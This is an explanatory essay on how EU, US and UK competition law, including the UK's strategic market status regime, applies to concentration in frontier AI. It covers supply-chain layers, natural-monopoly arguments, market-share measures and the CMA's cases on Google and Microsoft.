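# Using competition law to constrain concentration in frontier AI

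## What tools does competition law have, and what is frontier AI made of?

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, governs agreements between rival firms, mergers, and the conduct of firms that face too little competition. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. A small number of companies supply the chips, data centres, data and models used in this work, and American and European competition authorities have spent several years considering whether they can keep these markets open.

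Competition agencies' interest in AI comes partly from regret. Stucke and Ezrachi report in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that many competition officials admitted to them that their agencies had missed or underrated the forces that made Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft so powerful. The officials don't want to repeat this with AI. A separate worry is that a few organisations may come to control abilities that are dangerous in themselves, such as breaking into computer networks, whether or not they use them to make money. Competition law developed to deal with market power, and it addresses this second worry only indirectly.

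### From chips to users

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that does economic research for its mostly wealthy members, splits the AI industry into five layers in its June 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*. The layers run from hardware through cloud infrastructure, data and foundation models to the applications people use.

The first input is specialised chips, which developers use because training a large model means repeating simple arithmetic an enormous number of times. Nvidia, an American company, is the best-known designer of these chips. Designing them is a separate business from making them. In *On Labs and Fabs*, Aguirre (2024) traced the supply chain further back, to manufacturers such as TSMC and to ASML, which builds the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon.

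A chip on its own is of little use to a model developer. Earlier OECD work on AI infrastructure described how firms build chips into racks of servers, data-centre operators install the racks and supply them with power and network connections, and cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services sell access to the result. The combined capacity of chips and data centres is usually called "compute". Few developers can afford to build their own, so most rent, and according to Stucke and Ezrachi, some had to wait months for access in 2024. Others partnered with a cloud company, which invested in the developer and got much of the money back as payment for computing time.

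Data is the text, code, images and recordings from which a model learns. Developers gather some of it from the public web and license some from its owners. A few firms also generate a great deal through their own services. Google's search engine, for example, produces data on what people look for and choose, which a newcomer would struggle to collect.

Developers such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then use compute and data to train models. Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model, retrain it for a new purpose or try to strip out its safeguards, all without the developer's permission. Many developers therefore keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's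 software sends a request over the internet to the model, which runs on servers the developer controls or rents, and receives the answer. The customer never handles the weights, and the developer can set the price, watch for misuse and cut the customer off. Some developers publish weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 (though it kept back the training data and training code), and nobody can recall them once copies are in circulation.

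The last layer is distribution to users. Microsoft, for instance, has put its Copilot assistant into products that people already had. A firm that can do this can reach many people without persuading them to try something new, which gives it a considerable advantage over a developer with a better model but no such channel.

The industry is quite different from the competitive version that Stucke and Ezrachi sketch, in which every layer has several rivals and no firm works in more than one layer. On Aguirre's 2024 map, Google's parent company Alphabet was at the frontier in chip design, cloud services and models, while Anthropic was at the frontier only in models. A company like Anthropic has to buy computing capacity from firms whose models compete with its own. Such a supplier can raise its rival's costs, or serve the rival last when capacity is short. Most proposals for using competition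 law on frontier AI start from this fact.

### Market power, dominance and size

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) define market power as the ability to keep prices profitably above the competitive level for some time, or to keep output, quality, variety or innovation below that level. Market power is a matter of degree, and many ordinary firms have a little. Dominance is a threshold that a firm meets if it can act, to an appreciable extent, independently of its competitors, its customers and ultimately consumers.

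Before an authority can decide whether a firm is dominant, it generally has to define the market, which depends on what customers could use instead. If businesses find models from several developers more or less interchangeable, there is one broad market for model access, possibly with no dominant firm. If the strongest model does work that no other model can do, an authority might define the market more narrowly and find that a single developer holds nearly all of it.

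Assessments of dominance usually start with market share. Under EU case law, as summarised by the European Commission, a share of 50% or more held over a sustained period is evidence of dominance in all but exceptional circumstances. The Commission considers dominance unlikely below 40%, but still possible, for example where rivals lack the capacity to expand, which is a real constraint in an industry that has been short of chips. Market shares are weaker evidence in fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles, where a leader may soon lose its position, unless the shares stay high and stable. A firm can also be dominant while losing money, so a model developer could not avoid a finding of dominance by showing that it is unprofitable.

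Whether a firm is dominant can also depend on how hard it is for newcomers to enter the market and whether customers can push back. On entry, the Commission says specifically of AI that access to large, high-quality datasets and to the computing power to analyse them can be a barrier. On customers, the Commission considers that bargaining power that protects only some buyers may not be enough to rule out dominance. For example, a cloud company that could design its own chips has a credible threat to make against Nvidia, but a start-up does not.

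Several firms can also be dominant together if they behave as a single entity, either because of links between them or through tacit coordination. A handful of leading firms that compete hard with each other do not meet this test, and the Commission acknowledges that authorities have rarely brought cases based on tacit coordination.

Dominance is not itself an offence in EU or US law. EU law allows a firm to win a dominant position by its own skill, but then gives it a "special responsibility" not to distort competition. In the US Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), a telephone customer complained that Verizon had handled its rivals' orders badly to keep them out of the market. Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, held that a firm commits the offence of monopolisation only if it has monopoly power and acquired or kept that power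 wilfully, rather than by growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident." He reasoned that the chance to charge monopoly prices, at least for a short period, draws firms into taking risks, and that punishing success would remove that incentive.

The two systems differ on what a dominant firm may do with its position. Scalia treated high prices as lawful in themselves. In Europe, excessive prices can be an abuse, and the UK's *Competition Act 1998* also lists unfair prices as an example of abuse, along with limiting technical development in ways that harm consumers.

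Aguirre found that concentration within each layer of the frontier AI supply chain had come mainly from firms growing, and much less from firms buying their competitors. A company that leads because it built better chips or models has, so far, done nothing that these laws forbid. An authority that wants to act against it needs either evidence of bad conduct or a different kind of law.

### Rules after the event and rules in advance

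The older kind of law works case by case, after a firm has acted. It consists of Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty, Section 2 of the Sherman Act in the United States, and the "Chapter II prohibition" in the UK's Competition Act. In an Article 102 case, the authority must show that the firm is dominant and that its conduct distorts competition. The firm may then offer an objective justification, meaning a legitimate reason such as security. In the EU, it can be enough that the conduct is capable of shutting rivals out, so it is slightly inaccurate to describe these as rules applied after harm, as lawyers often do. In rare cases, the remedy requires the firm to share an input that rivals cannot do without, which lawyers call an essential facility.

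The main weakness of this approach is that it is slow. The Commission issued its decision against Google over the Android phone system in July 2018, before any of today's AI assistants existed, and the EU's Court of Justice gave judgment on Google's appeal in July 2026. To make such cases more predictable, the Commission adopted its first full guidelines on the exclusion of rivals this September and withdrew the guidance it had used since 2009, as it explains in *Application of Article 102 TFEU* (2026). Clearer rules may shorten arguments about the law, but they will not do much to shorten the work of establishing the facts, which takes a long time in a technical industry.

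Under the newer kind of law, a regulator first decides which firms the rules will cover, and those firms must then follow them whether or not anyone has shown that they abused their position. In the UK the regulator is the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). According to the CMA's *How the UK's digital markets competition regime works*, it can give a very large firm "strategic market status" (SMS) in a particular digital activity if an investigation, which usually takes nine months, finds that the firm's power there is substantial and entrenched. The CMA can then set conduct requirements, which are binding rules for that one firm. It can also make pro-competition interventions, which address a specific problem in the market, for instance by requiring that different companies' products work together.

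The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) serves the same purpose with less tailoring. It applies to "gatekeepers", large firms that the Commission has designated for one or more of the "core platform services" listed in the Act, and gives every gatekeeper the same fixed set of duties. The British method lets the regulator fit a rule to an unfamiliar product such as an AI model, whereas the European one is quicker to apply to products on the list but of little help with others.

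Setting rules in advance is also risky, because whoever writes them has to guess which conduct will matter in a market that may look different within a year. According to the OECD, early action may hamper innovation, while late action may come when concentration is already entrenched and hard to undo. The relationship between such rules and competition law also varies by jurisdiction. In the EU, a firm that has complied with other legislation can still face an Article 102 case over the same conduct. The US Supreme Court leaned the other way in *Trinko*, reasoning that antitrust courts have little to add where a regulator already polices an industry.

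Merger control lets an authority examine a takeover and try to stop it before it is complete. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to block Nvidia's plan to buy the chip-technology company Arm, arguing that Nvidia could then shut competitors out of Arm's designs, and the deal collapsed. Authorities have had fewer takeovers to review further down the supply chain, where cloud companies have mostly formed partnerships with AI developers instead.

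### Concentration in a market and concentration of capability

Each of these laws applies to a firm through what it supplies or buys. The UK's Chapter II prohibition concerns a dominant position "in a market". The Digital Markets Act covers services that gatekeepers provide or offer to users in the EU. Under the UK Parliament's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, a firm can have strategic market status only for a "digital activity", which means providing an internet service or digital content, paid or free, or doing something else for the purposes of providing it.

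Capability concentration, by contrast, means that few actors control the most powerful AI abilities, whether or not they sell them. For example, a developer might train a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software, judge it too dangerous to release, and keep it for internal research. The developer would then hold an ability that perhaps nobody else has, but the model would have no customers, price or market share. A regulator might argue that the research serves a product the company does sell, and the last words of the British definition leave room for that argument, but the regulator could then reach the model only through that product.

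Conversely, a firm can dominate a market with an ordinary product, because customers find it troublesome to switch or because the product came with software they already owned. An AI assistant built on a middling model could take most of the office software market this way. A competition authority would be right to be concerned, but we would learn almost nothing from that market share about who controls dangerous capabilities.

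The same limit on access can be seen as a safety precaution or a competition problem. In 2026 Anthropic gave only a select group of companies access to its Mythos models, citing cybersecurity. To someone worried about misuse, keeping the number of users small was a precaution. The OECD discusses the same release as a competition problem, on the grounds that selective access can give the chosen companies an undue advantage and make it costly for them to switch later. Both readings seem to merit attention, and they call for opposite remedies.

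The two kinds of concentration can also reinforce each other. The OECD counts self-improving AI capabilities among the features of the model layer that could make an early lead last. If a developer uses a withheld model to build its next products faster, an advantage that market shares don't reflect today may become a dominant position in a few years. A law that applies only once a firm is dominant would come too late to prevent this.

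So it matters which problem a measure is meant to solve. An order that makes a leading developer supply its model to rivals would reduce the developer's market power by giving more firms access to the model's capabilities. That access is the whole benefit of the order if the model drafts contracts, but it is also a danger if the model can break into a power company's network. An order to share computing power raises the same issue less directly, since the regulator would be providing the means to build a capability without knowing what the recipient will build. A developer that sells nothing may escape such orders altogether, however much power it holds.

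## How concentrated is frontier AI, and can it be measured?

In theory, frontier AI is likely to be concentrated in a few firms, because a model costs a great deal to train and very little to run. It is harder to tell whether this has happened, because which firm leads, and by how much, depends on which of the available figures are used.

### Why costs favour a few firms

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) made the theoretical case for expecting concentration, at a time when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals. Training is a fixed cost that covers chips, data, energy and the salaries of scarce researchers, and the developer pays it once however many people use the model. Running the trained model to answer a request (inference) costs little. The average cost of an answer therefore falls as the number of answers grows, so a newcomer needs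 many customers before its average cost comes close to the leader's.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model costs $1 billion and answering a query costs one cent. One firm answering 100 billion queries would spend $2 billion. Two firms that each trained a model and answered half the queries would spend $3 billion between them. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can serve it more cheaply than two or more could. In symbols, C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of producing a given output and Q₁ and Q₂ add up to Q.

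Vipra and Korinek added that there are large economies of scope. With fairly small changes, the same model can plan a holiday or find mistakes in code, so one company can serve several industries for less than several specialised companies could. They concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. A single producer would keep costs lowest, since rivals who train similar models pay for the same work twice, but it would have a lot of market power. They suggested that regulators might have to treat such firms rather like public utilities, with rules on price, quality and equal access.

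They expected more competition behind the frontier, because more engineers know how to build less advanced models, the computing resources are cheaper and easier to find, and smaller models need less of them. A few firms would set the price of the best models, while many others would compete for customers who could manage with less advanced ones.

Their paper gave costs of over $100 million to train GPT-4 and a reported $1.2 billion for the supercomputer that Microsoft built to train and run OpenAI's models. Those figures are now out of date, and their description of the frontier also dated quickly. In a revised version, *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) reported that 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard that ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. OpenAI's best model would beat the fourth-placed developer's only about 58% of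 the time. OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three 17 months after its founding.

By then, many observers thought that the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra compared this to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of interchangeable products undercut one another until the price falls to the cost of serving one more customer. This doesn't refute the natural-monopoly argument, because a price war is roughly what one would expect in the early stages of a natural monopoly. If every developer sells at running cost, none earns back what it spent on training, and some will eventually have to give up or find a richer owner. Korinek and Vipra still thought that economies of scale and scope could concentrate the industry later.

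In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) object that training costs look large only in absolute terms and should be judged relative to demand. In the example above, if customers make a trillion queries instead of 100 billion, one firm spends $11 billion and two firms spend $12 billion. Duplication then adds 9% to the total cost instead of 50%, which may be worth paying for a choice of supplier. For the real industry, they use a speculative figure of $1 billion for training GPT-5, about $5 billion for OpenAI's inference, and more than $13 billion for its expected revenue in 2025.

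Goldstein and Salib also argue that catching up with the leading developer is cheap, citing an estimate that training costs halve every eight months as techniques improve. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million, and V3 was far better than GPT-4. Critics replied that this figure leaves out the cost of the research that came before the training run. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's published figure leaves it out too.

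The omission seems more serious than Goldstein and Salib allow. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep paying for research and new training runs. They attribute the leading developers' heavy losses mostly to investment in research and growth, but if no developer can stop investing without falling behind, that investment is part of the cost of being in the market. Their argument is much more convincing for companies content to stay a few months behind.

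### Where the market begins and ends

To define a market, an authority usually starts with a narrow group of products and asks whether a single firm controlling them all could profitably impose a lasting price increase of 5 or 10%. If too many customers would leave, the authority adds the products they would switch to and repeats the test until it reaches a group for which the increase would be profitable.

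Testing how customers would respond to a 5% price rise works best when prices are stable and products change slowly. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word or other small unit of data, and GPT-5's launch price per token was an eighth of the price Goldstein and Salib give for OpenAI's previous best model. When customers are used to such large changes, it is hard to know what they would do about a 5% rise. The price per token is also a poor guide to the price of a finished job, because one model may need many more tokens than another to do the same job.

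Test scores don't establish which models are substitutes either. MIT Sloan describes research in which Nagle and Yue combined test results with records from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. They calculated that customers who switched to better-scoring open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, could cut their costs by more than 70% and improve measured performance by more than 14%. Many customers had evidently not switched. Perhaps the tests miss something that matters to them, or switching is harder than it looks. Either way, an authority that grouped models by their scores would probably define the market too broadly.

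Models also have too many uses to fit neatly into one market. The International Center for Law & Economics, which is sceptical of early intervention, argued in 2024 that the "AI market" consists of many distinct goods and services. A bank that wants a model to check its software may have three acceptable suppliers, while a shop that wants one to sort customer emails may have thirty.

Market boundaries also depend on what the customer is buying. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) points out that a developer selling access to its model can vary the speed, the reliability and the customer's place in the queue, and outsiders can't easily tell. Two customers who pay for the same model may therefore receive different products. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines buys no inference, but it has found a substitute for buying it. Because these boundaries are uncertain, the paper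 focuses on conduct that an authority can measure.

### The ranking depends on the measure

Even if an authority settles on a market, it still needs to calculate market shares. In *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, Thomas (2026) examines four ways to do this: by turnover, tokens processed, downloads, and web traffic. Thomas notes that comparable data covering the whole market are hard to find because people use models in so many ways.

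Turnover is the traditional measure of concentration. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, put Anthropic's share of business spending on models at 40% at the end of 2025, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* cites these figures and dismisses xAI, Meta and the open-weight developers as insignificant on that basis.

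A different company, OpenAI, leads among consumers. Goldstein and Salib cite a count of over 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, and a measure based on visits to chatbot websites would presumably favour OpenAI too. But web traffic doesn't include the requests that one company's software sends directly to another company's model, which is how many businesses use AI.

Token counts change the order again. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast processed more tokens than any other model on the platform in the week of 1 December 2025, with about 12% of the total. That same month, xAI accounted for very little business spending.

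Measuring market share by tokens rather than revenue favors open-weight models the most. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that they handled 56% of tokens on a similar service, run by the software company Vercel, in August 2026. Their share of revenue must be smaller because they are cheaper. If open-weight tokens cost 30% as much as closed ones, for example, 56% of the tokens would bring in about 28% of the revenue. Much of that would go to the company running the model, which may not be the one that built it.

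A large token count may not mean that a model is doing more work, either. By November 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, were sending 79% of the tokens on OpenRouter, up from 19% a year earlier. An agent may reread its own work dozens or hundreds of times, and each rereading adds to the count. OpenRouter's and Vercel's customers may also be atypical, because they want to be able to switch between models.

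Downloads are the least useful of the four for comparing open and closed developers, since nobody can download a closed model. They don't show much about use either, because one company may download a model and try it only once, while another runs a single copy for thousands of staff. Lambert (2026) maintains a public collection of such data and, in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". Large cloud companies probably run many of these models for customers, but he has not seen them publish usage by type of model.

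Thomas concludes that where an authority can't calculate reliable shares, the usual three steps of defining the market, measuring shares and assessing market power merge into a single analysis of competition. That seems right, and it makes a case against an AI developer harder to bring, because the authority can't use the EU's 50% threshold as a shortcut and has to show from the facts that customers could not turn to anyone else. Thomas calls for more empirical research, especially surveys.

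### A concentration index for cloud computing

Cloud companies at least publish their revenue, so their market is a better place to try out the standard measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The index is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. It runs from almost zero, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Under US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, although the threshold was 2,500 from 2010 to 2023.

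Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* gives worldwide shares of 28% for Amazon, 21% for Microsoft and 14% for Google in the last quarter of 2025. The squares of these shares are 784, 441 and 196, which add up to 1,421. The other 37% of the market belongs to firms whose shares we don't have. If those shares are all tiny, their squares add almost nothing and the index stays at about 1,420. The index is highest if two of those firms have 14% each, the most they can have without overtaking Google, and a third has 9%. That adds 196 + 196 + 81 = 473 and brings the index to about 1,890. We therefore can't tell from the top three shares alone whether this market was above or below the threshold.

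*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Synergy's market shares for the third quarter of 2026 as 26% for Amazon, 19% for Microsoft, 16% for Google, and 4% each for Oracle and Alibaba. Including the smaller firms Haranas lists, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is about 1,360, well below the threshold.

This offers little reassurance, because the figures cover all kinds of cloud services. Salesforce, which mainly sells software for managing customers, is listed with 2%. A developer that needs tens of thousands of advanced chips in one place can't get them from Salesforce, and an index for that kind of capacity might be much higher. Anthropic is also listed with 2%, although it rents computing capacity from other cloud companies, so the total may count some of the same money twice.

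The layers above and below the cloud look much more concentrated. Menlo's figures for business spending on models give an index of at least 2,770, however the remaining 12% is divided. The Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, put Nvidia's share of graphics processing units, the main type of AI chip, at 90% in 2025. That share alone would make the index for these chips at least 8,100.

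### Entrenchment or division of labour

An index describes a market at one moment, but regulators most want to know whether the leaders can stay ahead. Stucke and Ezrachi fear they can. They think digital markets tend to produce a few ecosystems that take most or all of the business, and that firms may use power in one layer of the AI supply chain to gain power in the next. Vipra and Korinek described ways to do this, such as building a model into office software people already use, or selling below cost until rivals give up. They also noted that OpenAI gave a few chosen partners access to GPT-4 before its release. One of them, the payments company Stripe, had received investment from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

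Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, thinks regulators have misread the ties between large platforms and AI developers. The platforms are good at supplying money and computing infrastructure, and the developers are good at building models, so partnerships between them divide the labour efficiently. Most developers work with several platforms, which makes it hard for any platform to shut out its rivals. Barnett also argues that independent developers would find it harder to enter the market without these deals.

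He also thinks regulators are too quick to assume that leading digital firms will stay dominant. Nokia and BlackBerry once looked unbeatable in mobile phones, and both collapsed after the iPhone and Android arrived. Microsoft Office lost a lot of its market to Google's free alternatives.

These examples show that a firm can lose a market quickly. It is less clear that they answer Stucke and Ezrachi's worry about ecosystems, since the firms that took over from Nokia and won customers from Microsoft were Apple and Google, two of the ecosystems in question. Google's own history in AI is better evidence for Barnett. As Goldstein and Salib point out, Google was the obvious candidate to monopolise the field in 2017, when it had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It also had plenty of money and computing power, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it.

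The cloud figures partly support both sides. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, Amazon lost three percentage points of the market and Google gained three, so the leaders are competing with each other. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, entered the top ten for the first time, as did Anthropic. But the combined share of the top three fell only from 62% to 61%.

### How long a lead lasts

The lead in AI models has changed hands often. Goldstein and Salib count four developers that could plausibly claim to have had the world's best model at some point in the past two or three years: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. OpenAI has sometimes lost first place on the leaderboard and regained it soon after by releasing an update. This is evidence against the idea that a developer with an early lead can't be overtaken, but a market led by the same four firms in turn is still an oligopoly.

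Open-weight developers put pressure on all four. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open AI, calculated a similar gap of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Nagle and Yue found that open models usually caught up within 13 weeks of a closed model's release, compared with 27 weeks a year earlier. These studies measure somewhat different things, but all find a gap of months. In a September 2026 index of general ability that Mozilla reproduces, the top four models were closed and the next four were open.

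Vipra and Korinek's prediction of a small group at the front and intense competition just behind it has therefore held up fairly well, although the single leader they described lost its advantage. A frontier developer can charge a high price only for work that no open model can do yet, and it has a few months before one can. That work may still be worth a great deal. If Menlo's figures are roughly right, nearly 90% of businesses' spending on models went to three closed developers even though cheaper models were not far behind.

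All these estimates of the gap cover only models that outside researchers can test. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, uses it internally until releasing it in July, and an open model matches it in November. The published gap would be four months, but the developer would have been ahead for ten. If it never released the model, there would be no published gap.

The sales data also omit any model that a developer keeps for its own staff, since such a model appears in none of Thomas's four measures. The developer's spending on compute might rise, but an outsider couldn't tell from the bill whether the chips were running a secret model or serving ordinary customers. Surveys of the kind Thomas recommends would not help much either, because the model would have few or no customers to survey. A regulator would have to ask the developer about it.

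## Can an AI developer be given strategic market status in the UK?

The CMA has given strategic market status to two companies so far, Google and Apple, and neither designation was for an AI model. The law does not rule out designating a company whose main business is models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. But the CMA would have to show that the company's market power is likely to last, which is difficult when the lead in AI models changes so often.

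British law removes one obstacle by letting the CMA assess a firm's power without first defining a market, as the regulator's *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025) explains. The taskforce that advised the government on the new law thought formal market definition was too rigid for digital products, because it forces a yes-or-no judgement about which firms are in the market. The CMA instead describes a "digital activity" that the firm carries out and assesses its power there. It still has to consider what else customers could use, so unreliable market shares remain a problem, but it can weigh several imperfect measures.

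### The test in the Act

The CMA can designate a firm only after an investigation, which it may open if it has reasonable grounds to think that the firm could meet the test. It then has nine months to decide, unless it extends the deadline. If it misses the deadline, the law treats it as having decided against designation.

The UK's statutory test for strategic market status begins with a digital activity. This means providing an internet service, providing digital content such as software, or doing anything else for the purpose of providing either, whether or not the customer pays. The CMA may treat several activities as one if they have similar purposes or work together to fulfil a specific purpose, and it can describe the combined activity in general terms, by brand name, or both.

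The activity must also have a link to the UK. It meets this requirement if it has a significant number of UK users, if the firm does business in the UK in relation to it, or if it is likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on UK trade.

The firm's turnover must also exceed £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide over the most recent 12 months for which the CMA can make an estimate. If turnover was higher in the 12 months before that, the CMA uses the earlier period, so one bad year doesn't exempt a firm. Revenue from unrelated businesses counts, and if the firm belongs to a group, so does the whole group's revenue.

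The firm must also have "substantial and entrenched market power" in the activity. To decide this, the CMA has to look at least five years ahead and consider developments it could expect if it did not designate the firm. According to the government's explanatory notes to the Act, which the CMA quotes, the aim is to identify power that is "neither small nor transient", and the CMA need not prove that the power will definitely last five years. It may also consider past and present conditions.

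Finally, the firm must have a position of strategic significance, which it can have in any of four ways. It may have reached a significant size in the activity, or many other businesses may use the activity in their own work. Its position may allow it to extend its power into a range of other activities, or to substantially influence how other firms behave.

A designation lasts five years, though the CMA can review it sooner. It lets the CMA write rules for the firm, but it imposes no duties by itself and isn't a finding of wrongdoing.

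### Google's search engine and the Gemini assistant

The CMA's interest in AI dates from May 2023, when it opened a review of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build other products. It published a first report that September and an update in April 2024. The update described more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. The CMA feared that firms controlling inputs such as compute might withhold them from rivals, that firms with many existing customers might steer them towards their own AI products, and that the partnerships might make both problems worse. These concerns are mostly about established companies extending their power into AI, and the CMA has since applied the new Act to AI in the same way, through products that were dominant long before chatbots.

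The CMA began with Google. It opened an investigation in January 2025 and designated the company in general search and search advertising that October. The evidence of market power was very strong. Google handled more than 90% of general searches in the UK, while Microsoft's Bing, the largest of the other traditional search engines, had less than 5%. No traditional rival had gained much ground for at least fifteen years. Strategic significance was also easy to show, since more than 200,000 businesses used Google's search advertising in the UK in 2024.

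The harder question was whether AI would soon end Google's dominance in search. ChatGPT received between one and two billion queries in the UK in June 2025. The CMA accepted that AI assistants were growing quickly, but people also use them for other tasks, such as drafting and coding. It therefore counted only the queries for which an assistant had used a search engine, since these were the most likely to replace a Google search. On that measure, assistants were still small compared with Google.

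The CMA also thought Google was well placed to respond. It had already added AI-written answers to its search engine and built its own assistant, Gemini. Google's data, its control of Android and the Chrome browser, and its agreements with other companies to distribute its search engine had long held back other search engines, and the CMA found that many of these barriers would hold back rival AI assistants too. It concluded that Google's power was entrenched even though the technology was changing fast.

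The designation covers two features of Google Search, AI Overviews (summaries above the ordinary results) and AI Mode (a tab where users can put questions to an AI model), but not the separate Gemini assistant. The CMA found that search results were only one of Gemini's many inputs, and that only some people used it much like a search engine. It called the evidence mixed and the assistant sector "relatively small, nascent, and highly dynamic." It may later add Gemini's search-like uses to the designation, after a public consultation.

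This is a defensible reading of the evidence in 2025, but the boundary looks fragile. The designation covers a question typed into AI Mode but not the same question typed into Gemini, and Google could move people from one to the other. The CMA has kept some protection against this. It left the Google News app out of the designation, for example, but said that it could still step in if Google used its power in search to favour the app, and the same reasoning presumably applies to Gemini. Before the final decision, the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, raised a related concern in its *KGI Comments on SMS Investigation into Google’s General Search Services* (2025). It supported covering AI Overviews and AI Mode but was uneasy about treating Gemini as if it were a regular "user" of Google's search engine.

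### Microsoft's office software and Copilot

The CMA opened a similar investigation into Microsoft in May 2026. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), published on 16 October, would give Microsoft strategic market status for its "business software ecosystem". The CMA has until 13 February 2027 to make the decision final. The status would cover five activities: operating systems for personal computers, operating systems for servers, productivity software such as Word and Excel, security software, and relational databases (EconoTimes, *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision*, 2026).

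The CMA provisionally found that Microsoft had a strong position in all five because switching was difficult. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, reports that the CMA attributed this to Microsoft's commercial practices and the advantages of using integrated products.

The CMA has mostly announced what it will examine on AI. It wants to know whether customers can freely choose the best AI tools for their needs, and whether other AI companies have a "level playing field" when competing with Microsoft's Copilot assistant, a phrase that *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026) quotes from the CMA. A designation in February would therefore not mean that Microsoft had treated rival AI tools unfairly. The CMA would still have to gather evidence on that before writing any rules about Copilot.

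In June an AI company responding as Anonymous Provider of AI Services (2026) told the CMA that AI would strengthen Microsoft's position. The usefulness of a workplace assistant depends on the emails, documents and meetings it can draw on, and in British organisations these are often in Microsoft's software. The company complained that Copilot had better access to this material than rival assistants did, and a better place on the screen. It added that customers had to buy a Copilot licence as well to use some of the best ways of connecting another company's AI to the material. Customers also tend to stay with Microsoft. The company cited the CMA's estimate that 20 to 30 million people in UK organisations use Microsoft's productivity software, and noted that public bodies usually sign contracts for at least three years.

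Microsoft (2026) had told the CMA the opposite, arguing that AI makes it much easier to build business software and that the success of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude was "fundamentally inconsistent" with the idea that its power was entrenched. It also said that customers could connect AI tools from Google, Anthropic and others to its software, and that Copilot was an optional paid extra.

The two accounts of how Microsoft sells Copilot are largely compatible. According to the anonymous company, Microsoft includes a basic version, Copilot Chat, in most of its business licences at no extra cost, and charges for the version that can answer questions from a user's own emails and meetings. So the full product is optional, as Microsoft says, but nearly every customer already has the basic one. The CMA can ask customers whether having the basic version stops them from considering rivals, and it has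 hired a research agency to study how organisations choose their software.

The popularity of rival assistants is weaker evidence than Microsoft suggests, because most of the five activities are not AI assistants. An office can pay for Claude and still depend on Excel, Outlook and Windows, in which case Claude's success does not reduce Microsoft's market power in those products. Microsoft would have a stronger argument if it could show that AI tools were starting to replace office software.

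Most of the organisations that responded sided with the CMA, though many had something to gain. Adshead (2026), in *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*, counted 25 in favour of designation at the first stage. Google, which sells competing office software and cloud services, supported the October proposal. Microsoft replied that the scope was too broad and that commercial success was not proof of entrenched power. ITIF, an American technology think tank, had made a similar complaint about scope in its *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026), and would prefer the CMA to deal with any problems through ordinary competition law.

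### Applying the test to OpenAI or Anthropic

A company that mainly develops models would easily meet several parts of the test. ChatGPT and Claude are services provided over the internet, and so is the API access that developers sell to other businesses. Publishing model weights for anyone to download would probably count as providing digital content, even if the developer charged nothing. The CMA would be wise to describe the activity in general terms, for instance as "providing general-purpose AI models to businesses", because a designation naming a particular model might be out of date within months.

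The UK link is just as easy to show, given how many people in Britain use ChatGPT. Strategic significance should also be easy to show, since a company needs to meet only one of the four conditions. OpenAI could meet one through the number of people who use its products. Anthropic has fewer consumers but could meet one through the many businesses that build its models into their own products.

UK law measures turnover over an actual 12-month period, but AI developers often announce annualised revenue, which is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. Suppose a developer's monthly sales rise steadily from £1 billion to £3 billion over a year. Its annualised revenue at the end of the year is £36 billion, but it has sold only about £24 billion of services, just short of the worldwide threshold.

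OpenAI's figures for 2025 also fall short of the £25 billion threshold (roughly $33 billion). The company expected revenue of a little over $13 billion (about £10 billion) for the year. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put annualised revenue at more than $20 billion (about £15 billion) by the end of the year. To pass the threshold on sales in 2026, OpenAI would need average monthly sales about two-thirds higher than at the end of 2025, which is well within reach for a company growing this quickly.

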